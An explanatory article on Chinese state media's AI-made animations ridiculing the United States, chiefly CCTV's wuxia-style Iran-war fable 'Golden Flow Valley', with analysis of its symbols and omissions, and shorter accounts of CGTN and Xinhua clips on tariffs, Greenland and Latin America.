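# Chinese state media's AI animations mocking the United States

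## What did the AP report, and what background does it need?

State media are news organisations that a government owns or directs. In China, they answer to the Communist Party. Since early 2026, several have released short AI animations mocking the United States. The best-known ones show America as an eagle and the countries it threatens as smaller animals.

On 11 April 2026 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published a report on these animations. Newspapers such as Newsday in New York carried the report. Its main claim was that the Chinese government, which tightly censors the internet at home, now uses social media and AI to promote its own view of the world, and often to ridicule the United States and President Donald Trump.

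The AP's leading example was the Golden Flow Valley film, a five-minute fable about the war in Iran. The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), released it in March 2026. In the film, a white eagle's army attacks a band of Persian cats, who lose their leader and close a trade route. It is in the style of wuxia, a Chinese genre of martial-arts fiction and film whose heroes wander a world of fighters called the jianghu. The other two examples came from Xinhua, the official news agency. In a February music video mocking Trump's threats to take over Greenland, a bald eagle in uniform sings about taking whatever it wants. In a March clip, posted after Trump's "Shield of the Americas" summit, an eagle in a suit cages small birds in the name of security.

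The AP tied the videos to President Xi Jinping's long campaign to give China a larger voice in world affairs. It also described them as part of a contest with Washington over information. By then, State Department cables had begun to describe foreign state messaging as a security threat.

The AP report mostly quoted opinions on whether the videos work. Shi Anbin, who directs a global media centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought AI "infotainment" was likely to be more effective at persuading young audiences abroad of Chinese viewpoints. Wang Zichen of the Center for China & Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the message "clearly resonates" with growing audiences. The AP cited no survey or experiment to support either claim, and both men work for institutions that have reason to stay on good terms with the government.

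Andrew Chubb, who studies political propaganda at Lancaster University in England, told the AP that the Golden Flow Valley film was "hardly even like propaganda" and closer to historical fiction. Propaganda is communication by a political actor meant to move opinion its way, whether the content is true or false, so a state broadcaster's fable about a war qualifies however good the drama is. Chubb's remark fits soft propaganda, which uses entertainment instead of slogans and official speeches. Disinformation is a narrower term for false content that someone spreads knowing it is false. A fable featuring an eagle with an evil laugh makes few claims that can be fact-checked, so it mostly falls outside that definition, even if it is one-sided.

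### The outlets and who directs them

Five Chinese outlets matter for the videos and for the coverage around them.

| Outlet | What it is | Who directs it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV | The state television broadcaster, part of China Media Group | The party's propaganda department | Home |
| CGTN | China Media Group's foreign-language channel | The party's propaganda department | Abroad |
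| Xinhua | The official news agency | The cabinet, under party leadership | Home and abroad |
| China Daily | An English-language newspaper | The party's propaganda department | Abroad, and foreigners in China |
| Global Times | A nationalist tabloid on world affairs | People's Daily, the party's own newspaper | Home in Chinese, abroad in English |

Scholars sometimes separate party media from state media. *How China sees the Iran War*, an analysis of Chinese commentary from India's Shiv Nadar University, classes People's Daily and Global Times as party media and Xinhua as state media. The two types differ in ownership, but this has little effect on their political line. In February 2016 Xi visited People's Daily, Xinhua and CCTV in a single day and set out the duties of party journalism in 48 Chinese characters, as Gao (2016) recounted on the party's news site. Xi said all Chinese media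 are "surnamed Party", according to a summary of his remarks by the Wilson Center, an American research institute. He also wanted them to tell China's stories and gain influence abroad.

The party distinguishes between foreign and domestic audiences. Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda* traces this split to the party's wartime base at Yan'an in the 1930s and 1940s, where "external propaganda" became a formal term for messages to people outside China. China Media Group is now a main channel for external propaganda, according to Bandurski's *Public Diplomacy*. Beijing has also paid for Xinhua and CCTV to reach foreign audiences in many languages. Fortune (2024) described local media groups setting up "international communication centers" with their own websites and social media accounts.

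CCTV speaks mainly to viewers in China, but its work can also reach foreign audiences online. Its Golden Flow Valley film reached English speakers after a user added subtitles and posted it on X.

### "Telling China's story well"

Xi gave the campaign its slogan at a national conference of propaganda officials on 19 August 2013, nine months after he became party leader. He told the officials to conduct external propaganda with care and find new methods for it, and he wanted new concepts and expressions that would join the Chinese and the foreign. *Telling China's Story Well*, an entry in the dictionary of party language by the China Media Project, a research group, translates the slogan as "telling China's story well, communicating China's voice well". The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2015) printed the Chinese sentence with the same date and occasion.

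The word "propaganda" in that sentence is xuanchuan, which lacks the English word's sinister connotations. Official translators nonetheless avoid "propaganda", and the authorised English text of the speech is titled *Strengthen Public Communication* (2025). Xi also used military language that day, ordering the propaganda apparatus to build "a strong army" to "seize the ground of new media", according to Huang in *Xi Jinping rallies party for propaganda war on internet*. The immediate target was the unruly internet inside China, where the authorities were then reining in celebrities with millions of followers.

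In party usage, the story in the slogan is the party's, and the party controls how others tell it. Foreigners may think the slogan means that Chinese people should tell their own stories, as a Thai news editor did in 2019 when his media group signed a partnership with Xinhua. The China Media Project uses his case to correct the mistake. According to the dictionary, one of the clearest definitions appears in a 2020 People's Daily article by Xu Shana, a provincial official of the All-China Women's Federation. Xu put the Communist Party at the core of the story and said the crux was to show why it "can", meaning why it governs competently. Around this core she placed the dream of national revival, traditional culture, and a peaceful rise that benefits every country.

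Xu also asked for a "counter-agenda", in which Chinese communicators would show their swords and explain from history how certain Western hegemonic countries are "self-interested, hypocritical and cold-blooded". Xu held no national propaganda post, so her article has no authority of its own, but it is evidence of how officials read the slogan. It also helps explain how a cartoon with no Chinese character in it could count as telling China's story. Making the United States look like a bully helps present China as the peaceful alternative, and a martial-arts setting brings in the traditional culture that Xu recommended.

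Xi repeated the task to the party's publicity agencies in August 2018 (An, *Xi*, China Daily, 2018). He discussed it most fully on 31 May 2021, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. In Xinhua's wording, carried in China Daily's *Xi stresses improving China's international communication capacity* (2021), he asked for greater "appeal and effectiveness" in international communication and for a "reliable, admirable and respectable image of China". Bloomberg's version, in Fortune's *A 'lovable' China?* (2021), was "trustworthy, lovable and respectable". "Admirable" and "lovable" both translate ke'ai, which can also mean "cute".

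Bloomberg read the session as a possible retreat from hard-edged diplomacy, since Xi also told officials to be "modest and humble". Two other accounts weaken that reading. *Xi wants a 'lovable' country*, another press account of the session, reports that Xi told the Politburo China was engaged in a "public opinion struggle". In Xinhua's report, he called for opposition to "unilateralism and hegemonism", the party's standard terms for American conduct. A charming film that is hostile to Washington fits both the lovable image Xi wanted and his call to oppose American conduct.

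Xi then told party organisations at every level to take on international communication and spend more on it, according to MEMRI (2021), an American institute that translates foreign media. South China Morning Post's *Why Beijing is struggling with its mission to 'tell China's story well'* described frustration among some of those involved that a campaign costing millions was doing little to sway opinion abroad. Later, journalists at the English-language outlets felt renewed pressure to get the message across as Beijing looked to new markets in the Global South and came to see the United States as more hostile, according to City AM's *Guerrilla influencers and AI news anchors*. A cheap format that people might enjoy watching had obvious appeal.

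### Entertainment before AI

The party had begun to change how it communicated at home years earlier. Its newspapers used to fill their pages with slogan-heavy speeches, and students and junior officials complained about the dry material they had to learn for exams on party history and ideology. Young people stopped listening, so the party, the AP reported, began using internet slang to retell its history and rap to praise its achievements. It recruited pop singers and actors for patriotic films and counted on their fans to fill cinemas, instead of relying on orders and free tickets as it once had. Television dramas about corrupt officials became hits because the plots and the acting were good.

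The film *Wolf Warrior 2* showed how large the audience for patriotic entertainment could be. In the summer of 2017 it earned 5.6 billion yuan (about $850 million), a Chinese box-office record, according to China Daily (2017). Its hero is a former special-forces soldier who rescues Chinese citizens and local people in a war-torn part of Africa. The film later gave its name to "wolf warrior diplomacy", the combative style that some observers thought Xi wanted to moderate in 2021.

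*Year Hare Affair* is a closer precedent for the AI videos. The series grew out of a web comic by the cartoonist Lin Chao and retells modern history with animals representing countries: China is a rabbit, the United States an eagle and Russia a bear. In *Crouching Rabbit, Hidden Dragon?*, a January 2026 journal article, Zhang and Hu closely read the series and used computational methods to analyze how its audience engaged with it. They argue that the animals turn abstract relations between states into something viewers can feel, and that institutional support made the series an effective tool for civic education.

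Zhang and Hu read the rabbit as ambiguous. Sometimes it is small and cute, a victim of stronger beasts, and sometimes it has a father's authority over others. The series can therefore present China as standing apart from the struggle for domination while looking forward to a future in which China dominates. Their method is suited to finding such meanings and showing that viewers responded, but it cannot establish that anyone changed their mind about the United States. A Chinese viewer who grew up with the rabbit and the eagle hardly needs a caption to know that the eagle in CCTV's later film stands for the United States.

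### The war behind the film

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched air strikes across Iran. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day (Chatham House, *US and Israel attack Iran, killing Khamenei. Tehran launches counterstrikes*, 2026). Trump said the aim was to remove "imminent threats from the Iranian regime". Indirect talks on Iran's nuclear programme had recently failed, and the two allies had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

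Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states. It also threatened and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed before the war. The threats and attacks had largely halted traffic by 26 March, the same month the film was released, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). In the film, the closed trade route represents Hormuz, and the leader the cats lose represents Khamenei.

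China had a stake in the war because it was the main buyer of Iran's crude oil and imported about half its own crude from the Middle East. Its foreign ministry condemned the killing of Khamenei as a violation of international law. *How China sees the Iran War* covers official statements and editorials from the first seventeen days of March, along with 741 social media hashtags about the conflict. American "hegemonism" and doubt that Washington could win quickly were leading themes. People's Daily warned against a return to the "law of the jungle", and many articles on the closure of Hormuz focused on the damage to trade and energy supplies without blaming Iran. CCTV's animators could therefore draw on an established political line.

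The war has continued despite several attempts to end it. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, three days before the AP report appeared. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final settlement, but they kept exchanging strikes (Brennan, *Iran live updates*, ABC News, 2026). *Iran in 2026* (House of Commons Library, 2026) reports that there were no talks by late August.

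On 4 December 2026 Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported the same day that more tankers had been attacked there. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. Its navy had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump maintained that he did not need a deal or a return to full-scale military action.

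## What happens in the Iran war film, and what does it leave out?

CCTV posted the Golden Flow Valley film on 18 March 2026, eighteen days after the first strikes on Iran. It ran in the broadcaster's column AI奇谈 (roughly "AI strange tales"). *How AI-Generated Allegory Functions In Digital Propaganda* (Andreas, Putra and Maulana, 2026) gives the film's official title as 止戈为武：流金谷无“鹰”家.

The part of the title before the colon is an old saying that stopping the weapon is the true martial skill. The part after it puns on yingjia (赢家), the Chinese word for "winner". CCTV replaced the first character with 鹰, which means "eagle" and is also pronounced ying, though in a different tone, and put it in quotation marks to make the pun obvious. The title means that Golden Flow Valley has no winner, and the written version also excludes the eagle.

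The pun is lost in English, and English sources use several names for the film. China-US Focus' *CCTV Makes an Anti-War AI Animation* (2026) uses "Art of Peace: Gold Flow Valley". The German broadcaster DW calls it "The Feuds of Liujin Valley", translating a nickname popular with Chinese viewers; "Liujin" means "golden flow". Andreas and his co-authors, who worked from a copy that appeared on YouTube on 21 March, call it "White Eagle Alliance vs. The Persian Cats".

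### The plot

The story takes place in a desert canyon in the jianghu. Trade has to pass through the canyon, and beneath it lies black iron essence, which the inhabitants need for forging weapons and for their livelihoods (Chen, *White eagles and Persian cats*). A crowned white eagle dominates the canyon and makes everyone pay for scarce goods in its own paper money, the "white eagle gold tickets" (Zheng, *How China's propaganda is spinning the Iran war*, DW, 2026).

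The eagle then kills the leader of the Persian cats. The surviving cats, who wear black cloaks according to an AP report carried by Newsday, vow to fight and send cheap wooden birds against the eagle. The eagle shoots them down with "anti-air golden needles", which cost far more than the birds. Its counsellor, a vulture, warns that spending at this rate will exhaust their side's resources. Soon afterwards, the eagle believes the cats are about to attack. It fires an even more advanced weapon, then finds that it has destroyed an army of scarecrows.

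Next, in the harshest scene, the eagle attacks a school, and the blast kills all but one of the kittens sitting at their desks. The cats become willing to accept losses that the richer eagle cannot understand. In the dialogue that Andreas and colleagues translated, the cats fire "for revenge", and a black-robed cat vows to cut the eagle off at "Heaven's Gorge", the narrow pass.

Both sides fight until they are exhausted. The eagle expects the rest of the valley to beg to join its coalition, and asks whether the camels are kneeling outside its door yet. Instead, merchant camels, bears and gazelles from a Chamber of Commerce form a caravan and go round the battle by the north face of the mountain. On the desert road they complain about how hard it has become to do business in the eagle's tickets. They trample the tickets and prepare to trade by barter and other means.

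At the end of the film, a brush paints the character 武, wu, meaning "martial", and breaks it into two parts: 止, "stop", and 戈, ge. According to an article in People's Daily, a ge was an ancient weapon, and the word also stands for war in general. This reading of the character comes from the Zuo Zhuan, a chronicle about 2,400 years old. There, King Zhuang of Chu refuses to put up a monument to a victory because he believes true martial merit lies in holding the weapon back.

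### What the symbols stand for

The script never mentions the war, but most of its symbols are easy to match with real people, things and events.

| In the film | What it stands for | The real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The valley and its pass | The Strait of Hormuz | A narrow sea passage that carried much of the world's oil |
| Black iron essence | Oil, with a hint of nuclear material | Gulf producers ship their oil through the strait; talks on Iran's nuclear programme had failed |
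| White eagle gold tickets | The US dollar | Sellers price most of the world's oil in dollars |
| The killing of the cats' leader | The killing of Ayatollah Khamenei | American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February |
| Wooden birds and golden needles | Drones and the weapons that shoot them down | The United States and Israel used expensive munitions against cheap Iranian drones |
| The scarecrow army | Decoys, or wasted firepower in general | No clear single event |
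| The attack on the school | The bombing of an Iranian school | American forces bombed a school |
| The closing of the pass | The closure of Hormuz | Iranian threats and attacks had largely halted shipping by late March |
| The caravan's detour | Trade that avoids both the war and Washington | The Persian Gulf has no other exit by sea |
| The trampled tickets | A move away from the dollar | Some governments want this; it had not happened |
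| The character 武 | A call to stop fighting | A classical saying, not an event |

### Which scenes rest on fact?

The film is most accurate about the leader's death, the school, the drones and the closed pass. All four are based on real events, although the script changes something about each.

In the film, the eagle acts alone in killing the cats' leader, and a still in DW's report shows it stabbing a cat. Iran's leader was in fact killed, but in a joint air campaign that also killed several other senior Iranian officials. The scene presents this military operation as a murder by one villain.

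The school scene is the film's most serious accusation. In *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, a University of Melbourne article, Alpert (2026) attributes the bombing of an Iranian school to American forces, so CCTV did not invent the event. But the scene also suggests that the attack was deliberate, which the bombing alone does not prove. Viewers who watch an eagle attack a classroom of kittens will probably conclude that it meant to kill them.

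The wooden birds fairly illustrate one real problem. As the vulture points out, shooting down a cheap drone with an expensive weapon is a bad bargain if the other side can keep sending drones. But the birds make Iran's arsenal look almost homemade. Iran also has missiles and has used them together with drones. CGTN's *Iran releases footage of 'attacks on US bases in Jordan'* (2026) reported a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards of one such combined strike in August.

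The black iron essence is a greater simplification. In the opening narration, it lies under the pass itself. Real oil comes from fields around the Gulf, many of them outside Iran, and is only shipped through the strait. Putting the oil under the strait makes the war look like a fight over treasure. Trump gave a different reason, an "imminent" threat from Iran, and viewers can doubt his reason without accepting the film's. China-US Focus interprets hints of an "evil fire" in the substance as nuclear energy, which would be a faint reference to the nuclear dispute that dominated diplomacy before the war.

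The gold tickets are a similar simplification. In the film, the eagle imposes its money on everyone. The dollar's role in the oil trade does give Washington power, but that role rests largely on habit and convenience. Buyers and sellers can agree on another currency, and some do.

The scarecrows may come more from Chinese literature than from the war. In *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic novel that most Chinese viewers know, a strategist sends boats lined with straw towards an enemy camp in fog and collects the arrows the enemy shoots at them. The scarecrow scene is a very similar joke, with the eagle as the one fooled. Armies do use decoys, so the scene is plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular American strike hit dummies.

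The film is most misleading when it shows the caravan going around the mountain, because a tanker inside the Gulf can leave only through Hormuz. Pipelines and roads can replace only part of that traffic. The closure hurt countries that had no part in the fighting, including China, which depends heavily on Middle Eastern oil, but the film presents it as a problem for the eagle that everyone else can avoid.

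CCTV released the film less than three weeks into the war, so the last part of the story was a forecast. The prediction that nobody would win quickly has held up well. CGTN's *Trump says Iran war will continue as Tehran shows no retreat* (2026) reported in November that Trump still thought the war was worth it but acknowledged that it had contributed to his party's loss of Congress. The prediction about the merchants has held up less well, since the US Navy later guided ships out of the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, the pass in the film.

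### Who is missing?

The film's largest omission is Israel, which fought from the first day, yet no animal clearly represents it. China-US Focus suggests that the vulture and a fox who circle the eagle could be read as hangers-on of the dominant power, in which case Israel could be one of them. But the vulture is a poor fit because its main role in the plot is to warn about the cost of the war, which sounds more like a worried American adviser than an ally that helped start the fighting.

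The same article links this gap to the name of the war. English speakers tend to name wars after the place where they happen, as with the Vietnam War and the Iraq War, which leaves out the United States even when it was a main combatant. The Chinese name, 美伊战争 ("US-Iran War"), includes the United States but leaves out Israel.

Chinese state media do not follow one rule on whether to mention Israel. In June, Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) referred to "US-Israeli strikes". A Chinese-language article from the same newspaper, Feng and Liu (2026), *“AI垃圾宣传时代”，美伊信息战如何过招*, calls the fighting the "US-Israel-Iran conflict" in its text, though its headline mentions only the United States and Iran. CCTV's team was therefore free to include Israel. Leaving it out makes the story simpler and keeps the blame on Washington, but the film's makers have not publicly said which consideration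 mattered more.

The Golden Flow Valley film also has no animal representing China, unlike *Year Hare Affair*, the series that Zhang and Hu studied, which has a rabbit. The film evokes China through its style. The fighting follows the conventions of wuxia, the Chinese martial arts genre, and China-US Focus wrote that the canyon recalled the Three Gorges on the Yangtze more than Hormuz. Zheng adds that the film plays on nostalgia for the Hong Kong kung fu films of the 1980s. The camels also talk about patience in terms similar to those Chinese diplomats use.

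This arrangement lets China supply the wisdom without having any interests in the story. If the film had included a Chinese animal, viewers might have asked awkward questions, such as why it bought so much of the cats' iron, why it did not help them when the eagle attacked, or whether it had tried to persuade them to reopen the pass.

The Gulf states appear only in the background, as camels among the merchants. In the war, Iran fired on them, and attacks on shipping threatened the exports on which several of them depend. The film leaves this out. No wooden birds land on the camels, and their only problem is the eagle's demand that they kneel, so Arab governments appear as victims of American pressure alone.

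The film shows very little of Iran's own conduct. The cats' leader first appears as a victim, and the plot leaves out how he ruled and what he did to other animals before the eagle came. Closing the pass looks like a justified response to murder. The cats are not entirely gentle, and they do not win. In one close-up, a masked cat with red eyes roars at the camera. But their violence is always a response to the eagle's. CCTV's portrayal matches the Chinese commentary in March, much of which did not blame Iran for closing Hormuz.

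### Anti-war fable, attack on America or advertisement for China?

China-US Focus interprets the film mainly as an anti-war fable. The film's title, its closing brushstroke and the exhaustion of both armies support this reading. The article comes from a Hong Kong website whose publisher, the China-United States Exchange Foundation, has close ties to Beijing, so a friendly reading is unsurprising. But the article also offers some criticism. It expects Western viewers to find the film Manichaean, dividing the world into good and evil, and describes the story as one of "the bully and the bullied".

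The film praises peace, but it treats the two sides differently. The eagle starts the war and kills the children, while the film presents the cats' readiness to sacrifice themselves as admirable. A viewer who accepts the lesson will mostly conclude that the United States should stop fighting.

Zheng places the film within a common official story in which the United States is an aggressive, declining hegemon, or dominant power, and China is a peaceful, rising power. Many scenes fit this story. The eagle wastes its costly weapons, falls for a trick with scarecrows, and then learns that the traders have left without it. Xinhua commentaries took the same position, arguing that Washington was fighting more for hegemony than for security.

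W.A. Figueroa, a historian of China's relations with the Middle East at the University of Groningen, also spoke to DW, about Beijing's messaging on the war in general rather than the film. He said Chinese officials called the war illegal from the start and contrasted a "steady, engaged, and diplomatic China" with an unpredictable United States. He thought they did this both to answer American accusations that China is the destabilising power and to show people at home that their country is doing well. Alicja Bachulska of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told DW that Chinese leaders look at every world event for ways to present the United States as neo-imperial and discredited.

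Zheng sees the merchants' escape as a veiled advertisement for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other links abroad. Although the camel caravan recalls the Silk Road, the programme's model, this reading has less support than the other two. The film shows no Chinese road or railway, and China-US Focus interprets the camels as Arabs imagining a new world order for themselves. The trampled tickets are a criticism of the dollar, but nothing in the film promotes a Chinese replacement.

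These readings are compatible, but the story of American decline explains the most scenes. It accounts for both the fighting and the ending, and for why a film about the virtue of peace spends so much time on the eagle's humiliation.

### A scene-by-scene study

Andreas and colleagues examined the film more systematically, using semiotics, the study of signs. They followed the French critic Roland Barthes, who separated three levels of meaning. Denotation is what the audience sees and hears. Connotation is what those sights and sounds suggest. Myth is a wider political idea that those suggestions make seem natural, as if nobody could reasonably disagree.

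The researchers watched the YouTube copy repeatedly and chose fifteen scenes by hand. They noted the camera work, sound and dialogue in each, then interpreted its denotation, connotation and myth. In the opening shot, for instance, the denotation is a black stone glowing red in dry ground. The connotation is a valuable and dangerous resource, possibly oil. The myth is that wars start over precious objects that somebody must seize or defend. In the last scene on their list, a camel looks into the camera and says that it is all "buying and selling", which they take to mean that war and diplomacy both follow economic interest.

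The researchers' main finding is that the film divides the conflict between aggression and domination on one side and resistance and defence on the other. The animals soften the political message and make it more emotional. By the end, the researchers argue, giving up the dollar looks like part of a moral struggle rather than a policy choice. This reading fits the plot well, though a two-sided scheme doesn't easily account for the merchants coming out on top.

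Several of the researchers' readings are doubtful. They recognise the kittens in the classroom as a reference to Iranian schoolgirls, but they also interpret the room as a place of training or indoctrination and derive from it the myth that education makes a nation strong. That lesson fits poorly with the plot, in which the eagle is about to destroy the school. In another scene, the crowned eagle sneers at the idea of a night attack. The researchers take him for an honourable leader who rejects deceit, which conflicts with their own finding that he represents aggression. A simpler explanation from the plot is that he is about to bomb the scarecrows.

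Some of the trouble may come from the dialogue, which the researchers had a GPT model translate from Chinese. They report no check by a Chinese speaker. They attach the line "Keep shooting until he has no wood left" to a scene of cats with a box of wooden birds, but the wood belongs to the cats, so the line would make more sense coming from the eagle's side. The translation could be wrong, or the line could be matched to the wrong picture, and the interpretation of the scene depends on both being right.

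Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that one film cannot represent all AI propaganda and that their own perspective shaped the results. They repeatedly call the film "persuasive", but they collected no data from viewers, so the word can refer only to how CCTV built the film, not to its effect on audiences.

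## Which other AI videos have Chinese state outlets made about the United States?

Chinese state outlets had been making AI videos about the United States for two years before CCTV's Golden Flow Valley film. CGTN released an AI-animated series about American decline in March 2024. Since then, CGTN, Xinhua and China Daily have used AI to make songs, a science-fiction short and cartoons about the United States. Most are in English and much shorter than CCTV's film.

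Chinese state outlets were mocking the United States on video before they used AI. In August 2018, during Trump's first trade war with China, CGTN published an English-language clip in which the presenter Cheng Lei read a sarcastic thank-you letter to him. According to Fortune (2018), the letter began "Thanks Mr. Trump, you are GREAT!" and thanked him for helping the rest of the world to "bond" and, on behalf of doctors, for getting people off American bourbon and bacon.

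The table lists the AI items with a known outlet and date, except CCTV's film. Xinhua's "AI Cartoon" label may also cover still images, so the June and October 2026 entries may not be videos.

| Date | Outlet and title | Format | Language | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | CGTN, "A Fractured America" | Animated series, episodes of just over a minute | English; Chinese subtitles on WeChat | YouTube, other Western platforms, WeChat | Inequality, strikes, the arms industry |
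| 3 April 2025 | CGTN, "Look What You Taxed Us Through" | Song, 2 min 42 s | English and Chinese lyrics on screen | CGTN's website, X, YouTube | Tariffs |
| 3 April 2025 | Xinhua, "T.A.R.I.F.F." | Science-fiction short, 3 min 18 s | English | YouTube, X | Tariffs |
| 16 January 2026 | China Daily, "Why Greenland?" | Rap short | English web page | China Daily's website | Greenland |
| January 2026 | Xinhua, reply to a White House penguin picture | Short clip | English caption | Social media | Greenland |
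| February 2026 | Xinhua, Greenland music video | Song | English | Social media | Greenland |
| March 2026 | Xinhua, "Shield of the Americas, or shackles of the Americas?" | 18-second clip | English | X, among others | Latin America |
| 7 June 2026 | Xinhua, "Uncle Sam's family dinner" | "AI Cartoon" | English | Xinhua's website | Cost of the Iran war |
| 4 July 2026 | Xinhua, "Happy 250th Birthday" | AI video | English | Xinhua's website, Facebook | America's history of war |
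| 24 October 2026 | Xinhua, "Denuclearization for thee, deterrence for me" | "AI Cartoon" | English | Xinhua's website | Nuclear weapons |

### "A Fractured America"

CGTN (2024) introduced the series on 17 March as a response to "the frequent chaos of America's democratic disturbances". Its First Voice unit produced the series, which has English narration in a robotic female voice. *China’s Cognitive Warfare Campaign Targets Americans with AI Generated Cartoons*, from the US-government-funded broadcaster VOA, describes the first three episodes.

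The first is about striking workers. The second accuses the American military of controlling the rest of the government, the media and the universities to make money from foreign conflicts. It starts with an anti-war protest in rural Virginia and later shows the Earth exploding. The third, "American Dream or American Mirage?", covers drug addiction, prison and the gap between rich and poor. It runs 65 seconds and ends with storm clouds over a city like New York, according to Al Jazeera's *China turns to AI in propaganda mocking the ‘American Dream’*.

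The narrator of the first episode says that more than 453,000 workers were taking action, and strikes on roughly that scale did happen in the United States in 2023, so VOA goes too far in calling the episode's crisis fictional. CGTN invented the pictures and drew a sweeping conclusion about the American system from those strikes. The second episode is much harder to defend, because CGTN made up both the protest and the all-powerful military. Henry Ajder, a British expert on generative AI, told Al Jazeera that the series did not try to pass as genuine video.

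CGTN clearly made the series for foreigners. It posted the episodes mainly on YouTube and Western social media, which the Chinese government blocks at home, and added Chinese subtitles only to the versions on WeChat, a Chinese app. VOA considered the series, which CGTN released under its own name, the first time that the Chinese government had openly used AI to sway Americans. Microsoft had found Chinese state-backed actors using AI-generated content from at least March 2023, some of it for covert influence operations in which the operators imitated American voters.

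Ruby Osman, writing in City AM, found the series bizarre in places and disliked the voiceover, but thought it far better than what Chinese state media usually produced. Al Jazeera noticed awkward grammar and pointed out that many of the complaints in the cartoons were ones Americans make online.

### The tariff videos

On 2 April 2025, Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from around the world. The rate for China was 34%, on top of 20% from earlier in the year. CGTN and Xinhua each released an AI video the next day.

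CGTN's video was a song addressed to Trump by an American consumer. "Groceries cost a kidney, gas a lung," a synthetic voice sings in the first verse, as quoted by Time. The video shows car factories and humanoid robots dancing in burned-out streets, according to The Star's *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs* (2025). It ends with criticism of the tariffs from The Economist and the Yale Budget Lab, an American research centre. CGTN joked in the caption that the track was AI-generated but the debt crisis was "100 percent human-made".

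Most of the song's argument was ordinary economics, since many economists expected American consumers to pay for the tariffs through higher prices. But the American narrator also complains that tariffs "killed our cheap Chinese cars". Chinese brands already had almost no cars on sale in the United States, so the complaint would fit a Chinese carmaker better than an American shopper.

In Xinhua's short, released through its English-language video brand New China TV, an American official called Dr. Mallory switches on a robot whose job is to tax imports and protect the American people. The robot tries moderate tariffs, and industrial production goes up. Dr. Mallory tells it to go further. Unemployment and living costs rise, trade breaks down, and the robot realizes that it is hurting the people it was built to protect. She argues that the tariffs serve the greater good, but the robot destroys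 both itself and her.

This argument is better than the song's because it covers the good that some tariffs might do before showing how they could go wrong. It is less fair about China's part, because the robot lists retaliation among the consequences of American policy, as if other governments had no choice. China retaliated the day after the film came out, with import duties and export curbs.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry released a gentler video that day. It mixed real pictures with others that Time thought were probably AI-generated, and set them to John Lennon's "Imagine" and the charity single "We Are the World". The ministry asked viewers to choose between a world of greed and tariffs and one of "shared prosperity". The video is not in the table because the ministry is not a news outlet.

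The state media clips carried clear AI notices but did not name the AI services behind them, BGR, a technology site, reported.

### Greenland

Trump's demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, gave Chinese outlets a simple story about a large country threatening a small one. Because Denmark is an American ally in NATO, they could also portray the United States as a danger to its friends.

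China Daily's *Why's the US craving Greenland?* (2026), an AI rap short released on 16 January, attributed American interest in the island to its Arctic position and minerals. In the accompanying text, China Daily said Washington was brushing off objections from Denmark and the European Union.

Xinhua's first contribution was a reply to an AI picture that the official White House account had posted on X. The picture showed Trump leading a penguin across the ice towards Greenland, with the caption "Embrace the penguin". Xinhua pointed out that no penguins live in the Arctic. "Even if there are penguins in Greenland, it would be like this," it added, above an AI video of Trump in an Uncle Sam costume dragging a penguin on a leash. LatestLY's *Donald Trump ‘Embrace the Penguin’ Meme* describes the exchange.

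Xinhua's song with the uniformed eagle followed in February. The eagle sings, "Anything I want, I'll get it. One way or another, I'll get it," according to the AP report carried by Newsday. The second line is close to what Trump told Congress in March 2025, when he said the United States would get Greenland "one way or the other". The song therefore exaggerates less than it might seem to, although it leaves out his stated reason, security.

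Chinese diplomats were much quieter about Greenland. *China and the dispute over Greenland*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, found that the Foreign Ministry criticised Washington for using a "China threat" as an excuse but otherwise said little. MERICS thought Beijing, which had shown interest in Greenland's infrastructure and minerals, probably wanted to avoid drawing attention to its own Arctic ambitions. Cartoons from Xinhua and China Daily let the state ridicule the United States without committing its diplomats to a position on the island.

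### The caged doves

In March 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted Xinhua's 18-second clip of the caged birds on X. A few days earlier, Trump had hosted leaders from 12 Latin American countries at the "Shield of the Americas" summit in Florida, where he proposed a regional military coalition.

*Chinese embassy mocks “Shield of the Americas” in AI video*, a CNN report by Munoz and Saltman, describes the embassy's video scene by scene. An eagle in a suit chairs a meeting of white doves, which seem to represent Latin American countries. The eagle presses a red button and an atomic bomb goes off. It then promises to "keep everyone safe" and produces a huge red, white and blue shield. The shield turns into a cage around the frightened doves, and the eagle tells them, "Relax, sometimes security comes with a little control."

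The clip answered a policy that was partly about China. At the summit, Trump warned of "hostile foreign influence" in the region. Four months earlier, his administration had declared that it would deny outside competitors control of strategically vital assets there. China is a major trading partner for much of Latin America, and the Chinese shipping company COSCO backed a large new port at Chancay in Peru. None of this appears in the video as CNN describes it, with an eagle and doves but no animal for China. The doves are also more helpless than the governments they represent. Most of the leaders at the summit were conservatives who had chosen to come, and some wanted American help with security while continuing to trade with China.

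By early Friday the video was no longer on the embassy's account, and CNN did not report why. The embassy may have decided the clip was too rude for a diplomatic mission, but this is a guess.

There is no confirmed AI video from a Chinese state outlet about the American action in Venezuela in January 2026. The action would have been an obvious subject for a similar cartoon, and one may well exist.

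### Did the mockery ease when Xi met Trump?

Xinhua continued to release such videos through the early summer. Its *AI Cartoon* (2026), "Uncle Sam's family dinner", published on 7 June, was about the cost of the Iran war to Americans. In the caption, Xinhua quoted an estimate by the American economic research firm Moody's Analytics that the war had cost US households $100 billion in three months, and invited readers to guess "where America's real priorities lie".

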